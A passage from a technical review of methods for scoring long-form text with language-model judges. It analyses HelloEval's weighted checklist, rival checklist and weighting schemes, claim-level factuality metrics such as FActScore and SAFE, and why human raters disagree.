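A last step spreads the scores out. Since 0.75 counts as acceptable, the program subtracts it and multiplies the rest by four. With the total written as a fraction,

$$S = (0.7603 - 0.75) \times 4 = 0.041$$

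or 4.1 on the scale that Que and colleagues print, where 0 is just acceptable, 100 is perfect and the worst possible score is -300. Their formula has the convenient side effect that lowering one answer by one step lowers the printed score by exactly the weight of that question. If GPT-4o had marked clarity one step lower, the summary would have lost 5.75 points. One step less on "flawless" would have cost it 20.03.

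The plain average of the same six answers is 0.792, which becomes 16.7 after the last step. The weights therefore lower this summary's score by more than 12 points, mainly because it did best on clarity, which has a small weight, and worst on flawlessness, which has a large one. On the original scale of 0 to 100, the difference is only about 3 points.

The sum also allows a good mark on one question to make up for a bad one on another, and people do not always grade like that. A summary that invents its central fact but gets full marks on the other five questions would lose the 18.35 points for accuracy and keep 81.66, well above the acceptable 75. In practice a judge would probably also mark it down on "flawless", and with a 0 there it would fail. The last question, though vague, is therefore useful because it lets a single fatal error count for more than its own weight.

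*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) tests the assumption of a weighted sum on much more data, 75,859 reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Reviewers there give an overall rating as well as scores on separate criteria. A strictly linear model predicted the overall ratings in held-out reviews worse than every more flexible version. The effect of a better score on one criterion on the overall rating depended substantially on the other scores. Experts reviewing research papers may weigh criteria differently from students reading summaries, but the finding makes it less likely that fixed weights can capture an overall judgement. More flexible formulas would need more ratings than HelloEval has for most of its subcategories.

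### How closely the scores match human ratings

Que and colleagues compared HelloEval with human ratings only on summaries, which is a strange choice for a method meant for long texts. Summaries were the shortest texts in the set and the only ones with a full source to check against, so a result for 500-word summaries is weak evidence of how closely HelloEval would match human ratings of 5,000-word stories.

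The comparison covers seven models and several rival methods. Two of the rivals also use GPT-4o to give a single score from 0 to 10, one with the checklist in the prompt and one without. Another takes the unweighted average of the checklist answers, like CheckEval, an earlier checklist method. METEOR measures word overlap, as ROUGE and BLEU do. The first column of figures gives the published Spearman correlations for individual summaries, and the second is calculated from each model's published average scores.

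| Method | Single summaries | Ranking of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| HelloEval | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Plain average of the checklist | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| One score, checklist in the prompt | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| One score, no checklist | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| METEOR | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| ROUGE-L | -0.06 | 0.29 |
| BLEU | -0.07 | 0.43 |

HelloEval has the highest correlation with human ratings, as Que and colleagues say, but that correlation is only 0.32. Anyone who used it to pick out individual bad summaries would make many mistakes. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain a figure that low, because the students' ratings correlated with each other at 0.70 on average.

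The methods HelloEval was compared with were also weak. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a small language model from 2019, correlated with the human ratings at 0.11, higher than GPT-4o's single score without the checklist. A whole number from 0 to 10 leaves many texts tied, while six answers on a five-step scale allow finer distinctions and average out some of the judge's errors. A stronger baseline would have used the probabilities behind GPT-4o's score, as G-Eval does, or the average of several runs. Without one, it is unclear how much of the checklist's advantage comes from better questions and how much from a finer score.

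The checklist's ranking of models closely matches the human one. Both ways of adding up the answers put the seven models in the same order, which differs from the human order only in that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2-72B are swapped. Human raters had scored those two 0.07 points apart. When GPT-4o gave a single score without the checklist, it ranked GPT-4o-mini first, though the human raters had it fourth, and ranked their favourite, Mistral-Large, sixth.

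The 0.96 is partly luck, however. The average human scores range only from 7.30 to 7.89, and the five lowest models are within 0.18 of each other. The published fit figures imply that the scores of individual summaries had a standard deviation of about 1 point, so an average over 100 summaries is uncertain by about 0.1. If people rated the summaries again, they might well put those five models in a different order.

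HelloEval also gives higher scores than the human raters did. Without the last step, its scores for the seven models average 81 out of 100, compared with 75 from the raters.

### The numbers behind the test

A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong if the two sets of scores were unrelated. It depends only on the correlation and the number of texts, so we can calculate the number of texts from the correlations and p-values in the paper. For the single scores from GPT-4o and the word-overlap metrics, this gives about 700, the expected number for 100 prompts and seven models. For HelloEval it gives about 239, and for the plain average of the checklist about 230. A correlation of 0.32 over 700 summaries would have a far smaller p-value than the one printed.

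The paper does not explain the difference. The program may have dropped responses for which GPT-4o returned a badly formatted list, or the team may have run the expensive checklist on only part of the data. The p-values may also be wrong. If the p-values are right, the correlations do not all cover the same summaries, and the comparison is less reliable than it appears.

With 239 texts, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.32 runs from about 0.20 to 0.43, which includes the plain average's 0.26. A test on paired scores could find a difference between the two methods, since they use the same answers, but Que and colleagues report no such test. HelloEval's lead over GPT-4o's single score without a checklist is too large to attribute to sampling error.

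### What favours the checklist in the test

The human ratings in the comparison follow the same guideline as those used for the fitting. Each rater had to answer the checklist first, then give an overall score based on the prompt, the response and those answers. Raters who have just assessed length, coverage and accuracy will probably reflect them in their overall scores. The test therefore measures agreement with people who grade the way HelloEval does. People who simply read the summaries and rated them might have agreed with it less.

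Evidence from tests on business decisions suggests that the order matters. For *EuroExec* (2026), evaluators filled in a checklist for language models' answers, scored the answers with a rubric and ranked them by preference. Pairs of evaluators agreed more on the share of checklist items fulfilled ($r = 0.52$) than on rubric scores ($r = 0.29$), but their preference rankings matched the rubric scores more closely than the checklist results. So a checklist can make people more consistent while moving them away from what they would otherwise prefer.

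The question about flawlessness adds to the problem because it asks for the same overall impression as the final score, on a coarser scale. Among the summaries, its weight ranges from 9.16 for meetings to 30.06 for academic articles. A regression that includes it is partly predicting the overall grade from a coarser version of the same grade, which raises $R^2$ without showing that the more specific questions predict the grade. It also brings back the kind of single verdict that HelloEval was meant to avoid. A general impression can still be a good predictor, and it catches faults that nobody thought to put on the checklist. A fit without that question would have shown how much the others contribute.

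All four models that supplied the fitting data are also among the seven in the comparison, and the fitting covered every summary prompt, so up to 400 of the 700 summaries may have helped set the weights being tested. This probably had little effect on the results, because fitting six or seven weights to 80 responses leaves little room for overfitting. Only LLaMA-3.1-70B, Qwen-2-72B and Mistral-Large were not used in the fitting. HelloEval put these three in the right order, but three models are too few to provide much evidence.

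HelloEval can favour longer texts, although Que and colleagues argue that it has no such bias because the judge scores each text alone instead of choosing between two. A judge can give a long text a higher score without comparing it with a shorter one, and the checklist explicitly awards points for length. In a news summary, being "sufficiently long and complete" is worth nearly 19 points out of 100. For some prompts the user does want a long text, but the score then partly measures length by design.

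### Whether the judge answers the questions well

When the weighted sum uses the students' own answers, $R^2$ for the five kinds of summary lies between 0.53 and 0.83, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.73 to 0.91 with their overall scores. When it uses GPT-4o's answers, the correlation is 0.32. Some of the drop is unsurprising, because the weights were fitted to the students' data, and the students' answers were used to predict their own scores. But most of it must come from GPT-4o answering the questions differently from the students, and better weights for the students' answers would not fix that.

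Que and colleagues checked the judge's answers in a different way. They sampled 200 checklist questions about responses by LLaMA-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, and showed three people each answer with the judge's reason for it. The three had to say whether the answer was reasonable. Their approval rates were:

| Judge | Answers called reasonable |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.8% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.7% |
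| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 82.7% |

Three people each gave a verdict on 200 questions, making 600 verdicts in total. GPT-4o's rate means that they rejected 43, which is 14 fewer than for Claude-3.5-Sonnet. The team considered the results good enough to recommend GPT-4o-mini as a cheaper judge.

The 92.8% measures people's approval of the judge's answers rather than the answers' accuracy. A person who sees a 0.75 with a fluent reason only has to find it defensible, and might have accepted a 0.5 with a similar reason. The reason also directs attention to the evidence the judge noticed and away from what it missed, and people have a strong incentive to agree when disagreeing would mean rereading a long text. Including some deliberately wrong answers would have shown how often people approve of anything plausible, but the team reports no such check. The three people's verdicts correlated with one another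 at only 0.44 to 0.63.

The team chose this test because people and model judges may understand a question differently, so a low correlation between their answers need not mean that the judge is wrong. This is a fair point about grading in general, but it does little to support HelloEval, because HelloEval's weights come from people's answers and it aims to reproduce people's scores. A judge with different but defensible standards will give the formula the wrong inputs. The students had already answered the same questions for thousands of responses without seeing GPT-4o's reasons, and a direct comparison with those answers would have been more informative.

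The regression could instead predict the students' overall scores from GPT-4o's checklist answers, a simple change that might help. If GPT-4o is bad at spotting factual errors, its answers on accuracy would then get a low weight, however much accuracy matters to people. This would require no new human ratings, and GPT-4o would supply the checklist answers for both fitting the weights and scoring.

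### What the weights add

The plain average of the checklist answers needs no human ratings, so comparing it with the weighted score shows how much the students' work helped. On single summaries, the weights raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.32, a gain that may be due to chance. The weights made no difference to the ranking of the seven models, and Pearson's correlation was slightly lower with them (0.79) than without them (0.81).

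Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking separate questions. Someone who only wants to know which of several models writes the best summaries could average the checklist answers without collecting the 2,588 ratings.

Weighting made more difference in a later test on Chinese writing. In *HoWToBench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score separate qualities of stories, essays, contracts and other texts. A language model set the weights for each prompt without using human ratings. For comparison, 36 annotators with a background in writing scored nine models' responses to 221 prompts, with two scores per response.

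Weighting the checklist answers, rather than taking a plain average, raised the Pearson correlation between the ranking of the nine models and the human ranking from 0.89 to 0.93. Kendall's tau rose from 0.61 to 0.83, which means 3 of the 36 pairs of models were in a different order from the human ranking, instead of 7. The gain is useful, but it comes from only four pairs. On the prompts that gave the models the most freedom, a single score for general impression did as well as the weighted scheme, with a Pearson correlation of 0.90 against 0.89. Using a detailed rubric in one call, without scoring each quality separately, matched the plain average at less than a fifth of the cost.

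Feng and colleagues give another reason to fix the weights in advance. When they let a judge choose its own criteria and combine them in a single reply, the balance between the criteria shifted from one run to the next, even on the same text. With explicit weights, the balance shifted less than a third as much. HelloEval's weights are fixed, so it scores all texts in a subcategory with the same formula, and developers who disagree with the formula can see it and change it. These advantages hold however closely the weights match human taste.

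### Later use and the human work saved

Other researchers have since used HelloBench mainly to test whether their own models improved. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) kept GPT-4o as the judge and acknowledged that such judges may be biased. *MemoryBench* (2025) reused some of the prompts in a test of memory, and *ArenaRL* (2026) used the open questions, summaries and writing prompts. *Writer-R1* (2026) ran the original evaluation program with a newer judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

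These are all applications of the method, and an independent test against human raters still seems to be missing. Changing the judge makes such a test more necessary. The weights can stay the same, because they never depended on GPT-4o's answers. But if a new judge gives 0.75 where GPT-4o gave 0.5, the printed score rises by the full weight of that question, so scores from two judges are not comparable. It is unknown whether a stronger judge would agree more closely with the students or find errors they had missed, which could lower its correlation with the human ratings.

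HelloEval saves human work only after its weights are first fitted. For that fitting, people have to agree on the criteria, answer the checklists and give overall scores, whereas a judge with a plain prompt needs none of this. Afterwards, scoring a new model takes only calls to the judge, so a developer can score each new version without hiring anyone. The main test of 23 models involved 14,881 responses, nearly six times as many as the students had rated.

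This holds only while the tasks and the standards stay the same. A new kind of text or a new group of readers requires a new checklist and new ratings. Doctors, for example, would be unlikely to accept weights based on students' ratings of answers about health. Even if the tasks don't change, the weights reflect the faults of four models from 2024, when severe repetition and refusals to write at length were common. A regression on responses from today's models could give quite different weights.

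## Other ways to divide a grade into smaller questions

HelloEval needed thousands of human ratings to fit its weights, and a plain average of the same answers did nearly as well. Other methods also divide the grade by criterion, but they differ in who writes the questions and how the answers are combined into a score. Some need no human ratings. Other work divides the text instead, extracting its factual claims and checking each against a source.

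### Yes-or-no questions that count equally

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) scores a text by the share of yes-or-no questions to which a judge answers yes. If the judge answers yes to 15 of 20 questions about a quality such as coherence, the text scores 0.75 for that quality. For news summaries, the researchers wrote 15 questions, three to five for each of coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. GPT-4o then added variations and more detailed versions. For example, it added a question about the spelling of names to one about whether all words are spelled correctly. It also removed unsuitable and repetitive questions, which left 113. The method needs human ratings only for testing.

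Lee and colleagues gave 12 judges the checklist and compared the results with single scores from G-Eval's prompt. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa, which correct for chance like Cohen's kappa but allow more than two raters. On summaries, alpha rose from 0.09 with G-Eval's prompt to 0.48 with the checklist, and kappa rose from 0.19 to 0.48. On chat replies, alpha rose from 0.06 to 0.45 and kappa from 0.34 to 0.45. They highlight an average gain of 0.45, which is larger than any of these gains and roughly matches the average gain in alpha within groups of similar judges.

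Some of the gain probably comes from asking easier questions. Judges seldom disagree about whether a name is spelled correctly, for example, but they can agree on many small answers and still disagree on the grade. The yes-or-no format alone does not explain the gain, because converting G-Eval's scores on summaries to two values raised alpha only to 0.11.

The gain in correlation with human ratings was smaller. Averaged over the 12 judges, Spearman's correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.48 to 0.55 on chat replies. Judges that had done badly with a single score improved most with a checklist. On summaries, GPT-4o went from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo only from 0.51 to 0.52. Two judges got worse on chat replies, with Mistral-Small falling from 0.58 to 0.47 and Qwen2.5-72B from 0.62 to 0.59. The comparison is a little unfair to G-Eval because it used G-Eval's printed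 scores, not the probabilities behind them.

Three people also answered the checklist for 20 summaries. Their totals correlated at 0.72 to 0.73 with the judges' totals and at 0.69 with the original human scores for the same summaries. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that part of the gap between CheckEval and human ratings comes from the checklist, so even a judge that answered every question correctly would not fully match the human ratings.

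Yes-or-no answers may suit long texts badly. A report can be coherent for four pages and incoherent after that, and neither "yes" nor "no" describes it. Lee and colleagues expect this problem in texts only two or three times longer than the ones they tested. HelloEval's five-step answers leave some room for partial success. Asking about each part of a report separately would also help, but it would require more questions.

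### Fitting the answers to human scores

Jain (2025), in *Human-Aligned Long-Form Evaluation (HALF-Eval)*, used much the same method as HelloEval to grade articles and blog posts of 1,000 to 2,000 words. Annotators answered a short checklist about originality, interest, coherence and relevance, and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. The judge was Amazon's Nova Pro.

A linear regression using the annotators' own answers missed an article's overall score by 0.82 points on average. HALF-Eval missed by 1.43 using the judge's answers, while a plain average of those answers missed by 1.28. The two methods were about equal on blog posts, at 2.04 and 2.01. HALF-Eval did better than the plain average on student essays (3.14 against 4.29), but neither result is useful, since guessing 5.5 every time would miss by 2.5 if the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10.

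The human annotators agreed too little for their ratings to be a good basis for fitting anything. Kappa between annotators was 0.30 for articles and 0.16 for blog posts. The intraclass correlations were negative, which means that two scores for the same text were no more alike than scores for different texts. Jain also reports that revised writing prompts improved the articles by 16%, but the same tool supplied the advice for the revision and measured the improvement.

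*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) predicts the score that a particular person would give a text, to account for disagreement among raters. Two people can notice the same faults and still give the text a 2 and a 4, because one cares more about brevity or is a harsher marker.

The researchers wrote nine questions about conversations in which a chatbot helps someone with Microsoft's cloud service. Eight cover qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations, and the ninth covers the user's overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4. The judge, GPT-3.5, answers each question in a separate call, and the program keeps the probability of every possible answer. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a prediction for each rater. In each of its layers, the weights for rater $a$ are $W + W^a$, where $W$ is shared by all raters and $W^a$ is the adjustment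 for rater $a$.

The network's training data consisted of 741 ratings that 24 professional annotators gave to conversations with simulated users. The test used 223 real conversations that 13 of those annotators held themselves and then rated.

| What the prediction of satisfaction uses | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| The judge's satisfaction score | 0.14 |
| The same score, adjusted to each rater | 0.21 |
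| All nine answers, not adjusted to the rater | 0.20 |
| All nine answers, adjusted to each rater | 0.35 |
| The same, plus the rater's own eight other answers | 0.72 |

The additional questions help, but most of their benefit depends on knowing who the rater is. The last row also suggests that, as in HelloEval, the judge's answers are a poor substitute for people's own. The judge was weak by today's standards, so a newer model might narrow the gap.

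Hashemi and colleagues also report that the method halves the typical error, from 0.82 points for a constant guess to about 0.4. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.40 on the simulated conversations, because a prediction with that correlation can reduce an error of 0.82 to $0.82\sqrt{1 - 0.40^2} = 0.75$ at best. They may have computed correlations separately for each rater, which would leave out the differences between harsh and lenient raters, the easiest part to learn.

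### Comparing a text with an expert's, item by item

A judge can confidently answer yes to "Does the summary state the remedy that the plaintiff sought?" when the summary states the wrong remedy. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) introduced a grading method called CLEAR, which guards against this by comparing each required item with an expert's text. The test set has 1,050 tasks of 11 kinds, from fields such as law, medicine and chemistry. For each kind, experts listed what the text must contain, or the team refined an established protocol. The list for summaries of court cases has 26 items and took more than ten hours to write.

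A model reads the text to be graded and copies out what it contains on each item, or "N/A" if there is nothing. The expert's text gets the same treatment. GPT-4o then compares the two entries for each item in both directions. Suppose the expert gives the remedy as damages and an injunction, and the graded summary mentions only damages. Everything in the summary's entry is also in the expert's, so the item counts towards precision. Part of the expert's entry is missing from the summary's, so the item does not count towards recall. With $P$ and $R$ for the shares of items that pass each test, the score for the text is

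$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Every item counts equally. CLEAR needs no human ratings, but it needs an expert's answer to every task, which may cost more.

*ExpertLongBench* first tested 11 models, and the best scored only 26.8 out of 100. In a later version with 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 33.4. The first 11 models had written something on more than 67% of the required items, so checking only whether each item was present would have produced much higher scores. In summaries of companies' sustainability reports, covering more items was associated with lower scores.

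However, CLEAR may be too strict. Each comparison is all or nothing, so an item can fail on precision because of one correct detail that the expert's text doesn't include. This could explain some of the very low scores for the longest texts, statements of fact for legal briefs, on which no model reached 8.

Ruan and colleagues checked the separate steps. On two kinds of task, the entries that GPT-4o copied from the experts' texts were over 90% faithful and complete. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed on the comparisons with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.89. These are good results for the steps, but they do not show whether an expert would prefer the higher-scoring of two summaries.

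### Checklists written by a model

Most teams can't spend ten hours of expert work on each checklist, so many methods have a model write the questions. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software toolkit, includes ten published set-ups for generating and scoring checklists. It is less clear whether the resulting checklists are useful.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write checklists for individual prompts in six ways:

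- with a basic instruction
- with half as many questions
- with one and a half times as many questions
- with details of a possible correct answer
- with a round of criticism and revision
- with a prompt from earlier work

Eight judge models, ranging from 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, answered the questions and then gave their own verdicts, whereas in CheckEval a program adds up the answers. The judges graded 885 pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one, and 250 single responses that three experts had rated from 1 to 5.

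The team also tested using checklists selectively. Each judge first graded an answer or pair of answers ten times without a checklist, and received a checklist only if its verdicts varied too much. In pairwise comparison, bootstrap tests showed significant differences in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, and using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges. In direct scoring, the tests showed no significant differences. No method of writing the checklist questions was best throughout.

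One possible reason for the difference is that a checklist gives an undecided judge specific points on which to compare two answers, but doesn't define what separates a 3 from a 4. The direct-scoring test was also less likely to detect a gain, because it had fewer answers and the experts' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.35 on the easier prompts and 0.52 on the harder ones.

Furuhashi and colleagues then removed questions one at a time to see which removals brought the smallest judge closer to the human verdicts. In checklists that had moved the judge further from those verdicts, about 40% of the questions were harmful, though most only slightly. When the researchers read a sample of harmful questions, they considered over 85% usable, and most of these matched questions that people had written for the same prompts. They suspect that the human raters were inconsistent. A reasonable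 question may also have little to do with how much people like an answer.

### When equal weights are enough

Fitted weights often add little. Lee and colleagues fitted weights by regression on a fifth of their summaries, which improved correlation with human ratings for only 2 of the 12 judges. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.48. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's answers fixed, changed only how the answers were added up, and found no consistent gain from weighting.

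There is a mathematical reason for this. Suppose a checklist has $n$ questions, the answers all vary by the same amount, and any two of them correlate at $r$. If the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the correlation between the weighted score and the plain average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r + (1-r)/n}{r + (1-r)\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

In practice, the choice of weights often hardly changes the order of the texts, because good texts tend to be good in several ways at once, and judges exaggerate this when they answer many questions in one reply. HelloEval's six weights for news summaries, for example, range from 5.75 to 20.50 out of 100. As fractions, their squares add up to 0.182, compared with 0.167 for equal weights. The weighted score and the plain average correlate at 0.99 if the answers correlate at 0.5, and at 0.96 even if the answers are unrelated.

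Weights matter more when one question counts far more than the others and the answers are only weakly correlated. If one of six questions gets half the weight, the others get a tenth each, and the answers correlate with each other at 0.1, the correlation between the weighted and plain averages falls to 0.82.

Writing for online shops seems to be such a case. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) graded writing for 69 tasks in *EcomWriteBench*, such as product descriptions, customer replies and delivery notices. Format got the largest weight for food delivery recommendations, which have to fit a fixed display, and style got the largest weight for user reviews. On new prompts, the weighted scores agreed with retail workers' choices between two answers 89.0% of the time, compared with 78.5% for an ordinary judge score. They also agreed more often than equally weighted scores and four other methods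 fitted to human judgements. These figures come only from pairs on which the workers were unanimous, so agreement on disputed pairs would probably be lower.

Their way of fitting weights also helps when a task has few ratings. For each pair $p$, let $\Delta_p$ list how far the preferred answer leads on each criterion, with negative numbers where it trails. The program looks for weights $w$, none of them negative, that minimise

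$$\sum_p \max(0,\ 1 - w \cdot \Delta_p)^2 + \mu \lVert w - w_{\text{category}} \rVert^2$$

The sum penalises every pair in which the preferred answer's weighted lead is less than 1. The other term, whose strength is $\mu$, keeps a task's weights close to those of its category, and a similar term keeps the category's weights close to those fitted on all tasks. Data from other tasks can therefore help set the weights for a task with few pairs. HelloEval has no such terms for its subcategory with eight responses and six weights.

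Weighting criteria by how important experts say they are may not work. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), weights learned from labelled data did better than equal weights in nine of ten settings, but the official weights that came with the test set did worse than equal weights in four settings and no better in two. A criterion that every text meets cannot affect the ranking, however important it is, and giving more weight to one that the judge often gets wrong adds more error. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that judges can check a word limit almost without error but are much less reliable on tone. Still, *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) improved on equal weights by up to 5.79% without human ratings, by having a model compare the importance of criteria in pairs.

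Regression can recover the weights of criteria if raters actually used weights. *Autorubric* (2026) includes exam answers that teaching assistants had marked with one or two points per criterion. On three of four questions, a regression recovered the points almost exactly, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.985. On the fourth, $R^2$ was 0.54, largely because the assistants had given 13 students full marks without ticking any criteria. Overall human scores for long texts are probably more like the scores on the fourth question. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default, unless a team has plenty of ratings and a task where one failure can ruin the whole text.

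### Checking a text claim by claim

A judge asked whether a whole report is accurate can easily miss a wrong date on page six. Claim-by-claim methods instead check each fact separately. Min and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with FActScore, which they applied to biographies. Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024 in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, and Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced VeriScore later that year. In all three methods, a model extracts claims from the text, a search finds evidence, a model labels each claim as supported or not, and a program counts the labels.

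| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract claims | every short statement of fact in each sentence | the same, rewritten to make sense alone, with irrelevant ones dropped | only statements that a source could confirm, leaving out opinions and advice |
| Find evidence | passages from Wikipedia | several Google searches per claim | one Google search per claim |
| Compute the score | precision | precision and recall | precision and recall |

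Let $S$ be the number of supported claims and $N$ the number of unsupported ones. Precision is the share of claims with support:

$$P = \frac{S}{S + N}$$

Precision alone rewards saying very little, so SAFE and VeriScore add a form of recall. They choose a number $K$ of supported claims that a good answer should contain, and compute

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\ 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

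In SAFE the user picks $K$. VeriScore uses the median number of claims in answers of the same kind.

Suppose an answer about the Suez Canal contains 25 statements. Five are opinions, such as "the canal is a marvel", and search results support 16 of the other 20. Precision is 16/20, or 0.80. Keeping the opinions and counting them as unsupported would lower precision to 16/25, or 0.64. With $K = 40$, recall is 16/40, or 0.40, and $F_1@K$ is 0.53. The table compares this answer with two others.

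| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | $F_1@40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with four errors | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Short, with no errors | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Forty true statements about ships | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The short answer scores higher than the long one on precision but lower on $F_1@K$. The result also depends on how finely the model splits sentences. "The canal opened in 1869 and joins the Mediterranean to the Black Sea" counts as one false claim if left whole, or as one true claim and one false claim if split in two.

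### Agreement with human fact-checkers

The automatic version of FActScore estimated the overall share of a model's claims that were supported to within 2 percentage points of the human figure. Because this compares totals for a whole model, wrongly accepted claims and wrongly rejected ones can cancel out.

SAFE's labels matched those of human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 individual claims. When Wei and colleagues examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76. The annotators had worked from Wikipedia while SAFE could search the web, which may partly explain this. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators. People who compared claims extracted from eight kinds of text found VeriScore's more sensible than those from rival methods, which supports its extraction step but not its labels.

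These original methods relied on models that are now old, and later work has tried to make the methods faster or more complete. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains one model with 8 billion parameters to extract and check all the claims in a single pass, and runs 6.6 times faster than VeriScore. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single texts and 0.94 by system, but a model that matches an older automatic method also copies some of its mistakes. *VeriFact* (2025) repairs claims that lost necessary context during extraction. Its test set measures recall against a list of facts from reference answers, which is an improvement on counting up to $K$.

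### True but unhelpful

The forty statements about ships get a perfect score because the formula has no term for the question. SAFE's relevance check would remove some of them, but it would probably keep forty true facts about the canal's dimensions in an answer to someone who asked why it was built. Recall up to $K$ makes this worse, since padding raises the score until the count reaches $K$. The formula also weights all errors equally, so a wrong dose in a medical answer lowers the score no more than a wrong year in its history section. It doesn't measure whether the claims are in a sensible order or whether the argument connecting them is sound.

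In real conversations, FActScore can have little to do with usefulness. Hashemi and colleagues ran it on the 223 conversations about cloud computing, with relevant web pages as its source. Its correlation with users' satisfaction was 0.22, about the same as for GPT-3.5's single score adjusted to each rater. Satisfied users may not know that an answer is wrong, and an accurate answer can be long-winded or miss the point, so the low correlation doesn't mean that fact-checking failed. It is a reason to report factual precision and usefulness separately, because in a weighted sum like HelloEval's, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Requiring a minimum level of precision and using a checklist for everything else avoids that.

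## How reliable the human ratings are

Researchers test language-model judges against human ratings, but two people who read the same long text often rate it differently. The annotators who rated blog posts for HALF-Eval, for example, agreed only slightly (kappa = 0.16). When a judge's scores correlate weakly with ratings like these, the cause may be a poor judge, unreliable ratings or both.

### Why people disagree

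Reading long texts is tiring, which may affect raters' judgments. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of stories, and three reported fatigue afterwards. One thought the fatigue would have changed their ratings, and the other two answered "maybe". Such reports may understate the problem, since tired readers don't know what they missed. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) cites earlier research finding that tired raters settle for an answer that is good enough, and that raters' standards shift as they gain experience.

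Skimming is worse in one respect, because it can make raters agree. Someone who skims a ten-page report will notice its headings and style, but probably not a table that contradicts the text. If all three raters skim, they may all miss the same error and give similar scores.

Raters also differ in skill and motivation. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), students marked sentences that express an evaluation, and their agreement was below 0.50 in some subject areas. Agreement varied with which students had worked on a text, as well as with its subject. The paper's explanations include limited English, low interest, fatigue and trouble with the topic.

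Even careful raters disagree if the criteria are unclear. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which lack the context needed to interpret them, from vague concepts, which are not well defined. "Is the report complete?" is ambiguous if the rater doesn't know whether the reader is a beginner or a specialist, and more context can fix that. "Is it insightful?" is vague even if the rater knows who the reader is, so it needs a definition, though a narrow one may leave out part of what people value.

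Some disagreement remains because raters want different things. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), raters compared long texts that imitated a given author's style. Their agreement was 0.779 on which text answered the request better, 0.641 on which came closer to the style, and low on which would be most useful to them. Raters also disagree because they know different things. In *EvalAgent* (2025), raters judged how obvious and how useful various grading criteria were, and kappa averaged 0.34 for both. A criterion that is obvious to an expert may be new to someone else without either rater being mistaken.

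Ratings can also depend on what people heard beforehand. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people use a chatbot after reading a description that overstated, understated or matched its abilities. Before using it, people who had read the overstated description rated its intelligence 5.46 on a scale of 1 to 7, and those who had read the understated one rated it 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The participants rated a chatbot rather than single texts, but a rater who knows which model wrote a report could easily be biased in the same way. Hiring more raters would not help if they had all heard the same things about the model.

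### Random error and defensible disagreement

It helps to write the score that rater $a$ gives text $i$ as a sum:

$$x_{ia} = q_i + h_a + t_{ia} + e_{ia}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of text $i$ as raters see it on average, $h_a$ is how generous or harsh rater $a$ is, $t_{ia}$ is how much rater $a$'s taste favours text $i$, and $e_{ia}$ is the only random error, a slip such as missing a paragraph.

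If each rater reads each text only once, the ratings aren't enough to separate taste from slips. Having the same people rate the same texts again some weeks later would separate them, because a rater's taste mostly stays the same while slips vary. Suppose different raters correlate at 0.3 with each other, but each correlates at 0.8 with their own earlier ratings. Ignoring differences in how harsh raters are, shared judgments of quality then account for 30% of the variation in scores, taste for 50%, and slips for the remaining 20%, which is the only part that better attention checks could reduce.

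A single person may also find more than one rating reasonable, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most studies don't record this because they make raters pick one option. If a rater would accept either a 3 or a 4 but has to choose one, the judge gets no credit for giving the other.

A lot of information can be lost. In the invented example below, two groups of 100 raters answer "Is this report coherent?" Raters who find both answers reasonable choose "yes" half the time.

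| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Find only "yes" reasonable | 60 | 20 |
| Find only "no" reasonable | 40 | 0 |
| Find both reasonable | 0 | 80 |
| **Answer "yes" when they must choose** | **60** | **60** |
| **Would accept "yes"** | **60** | **100** |

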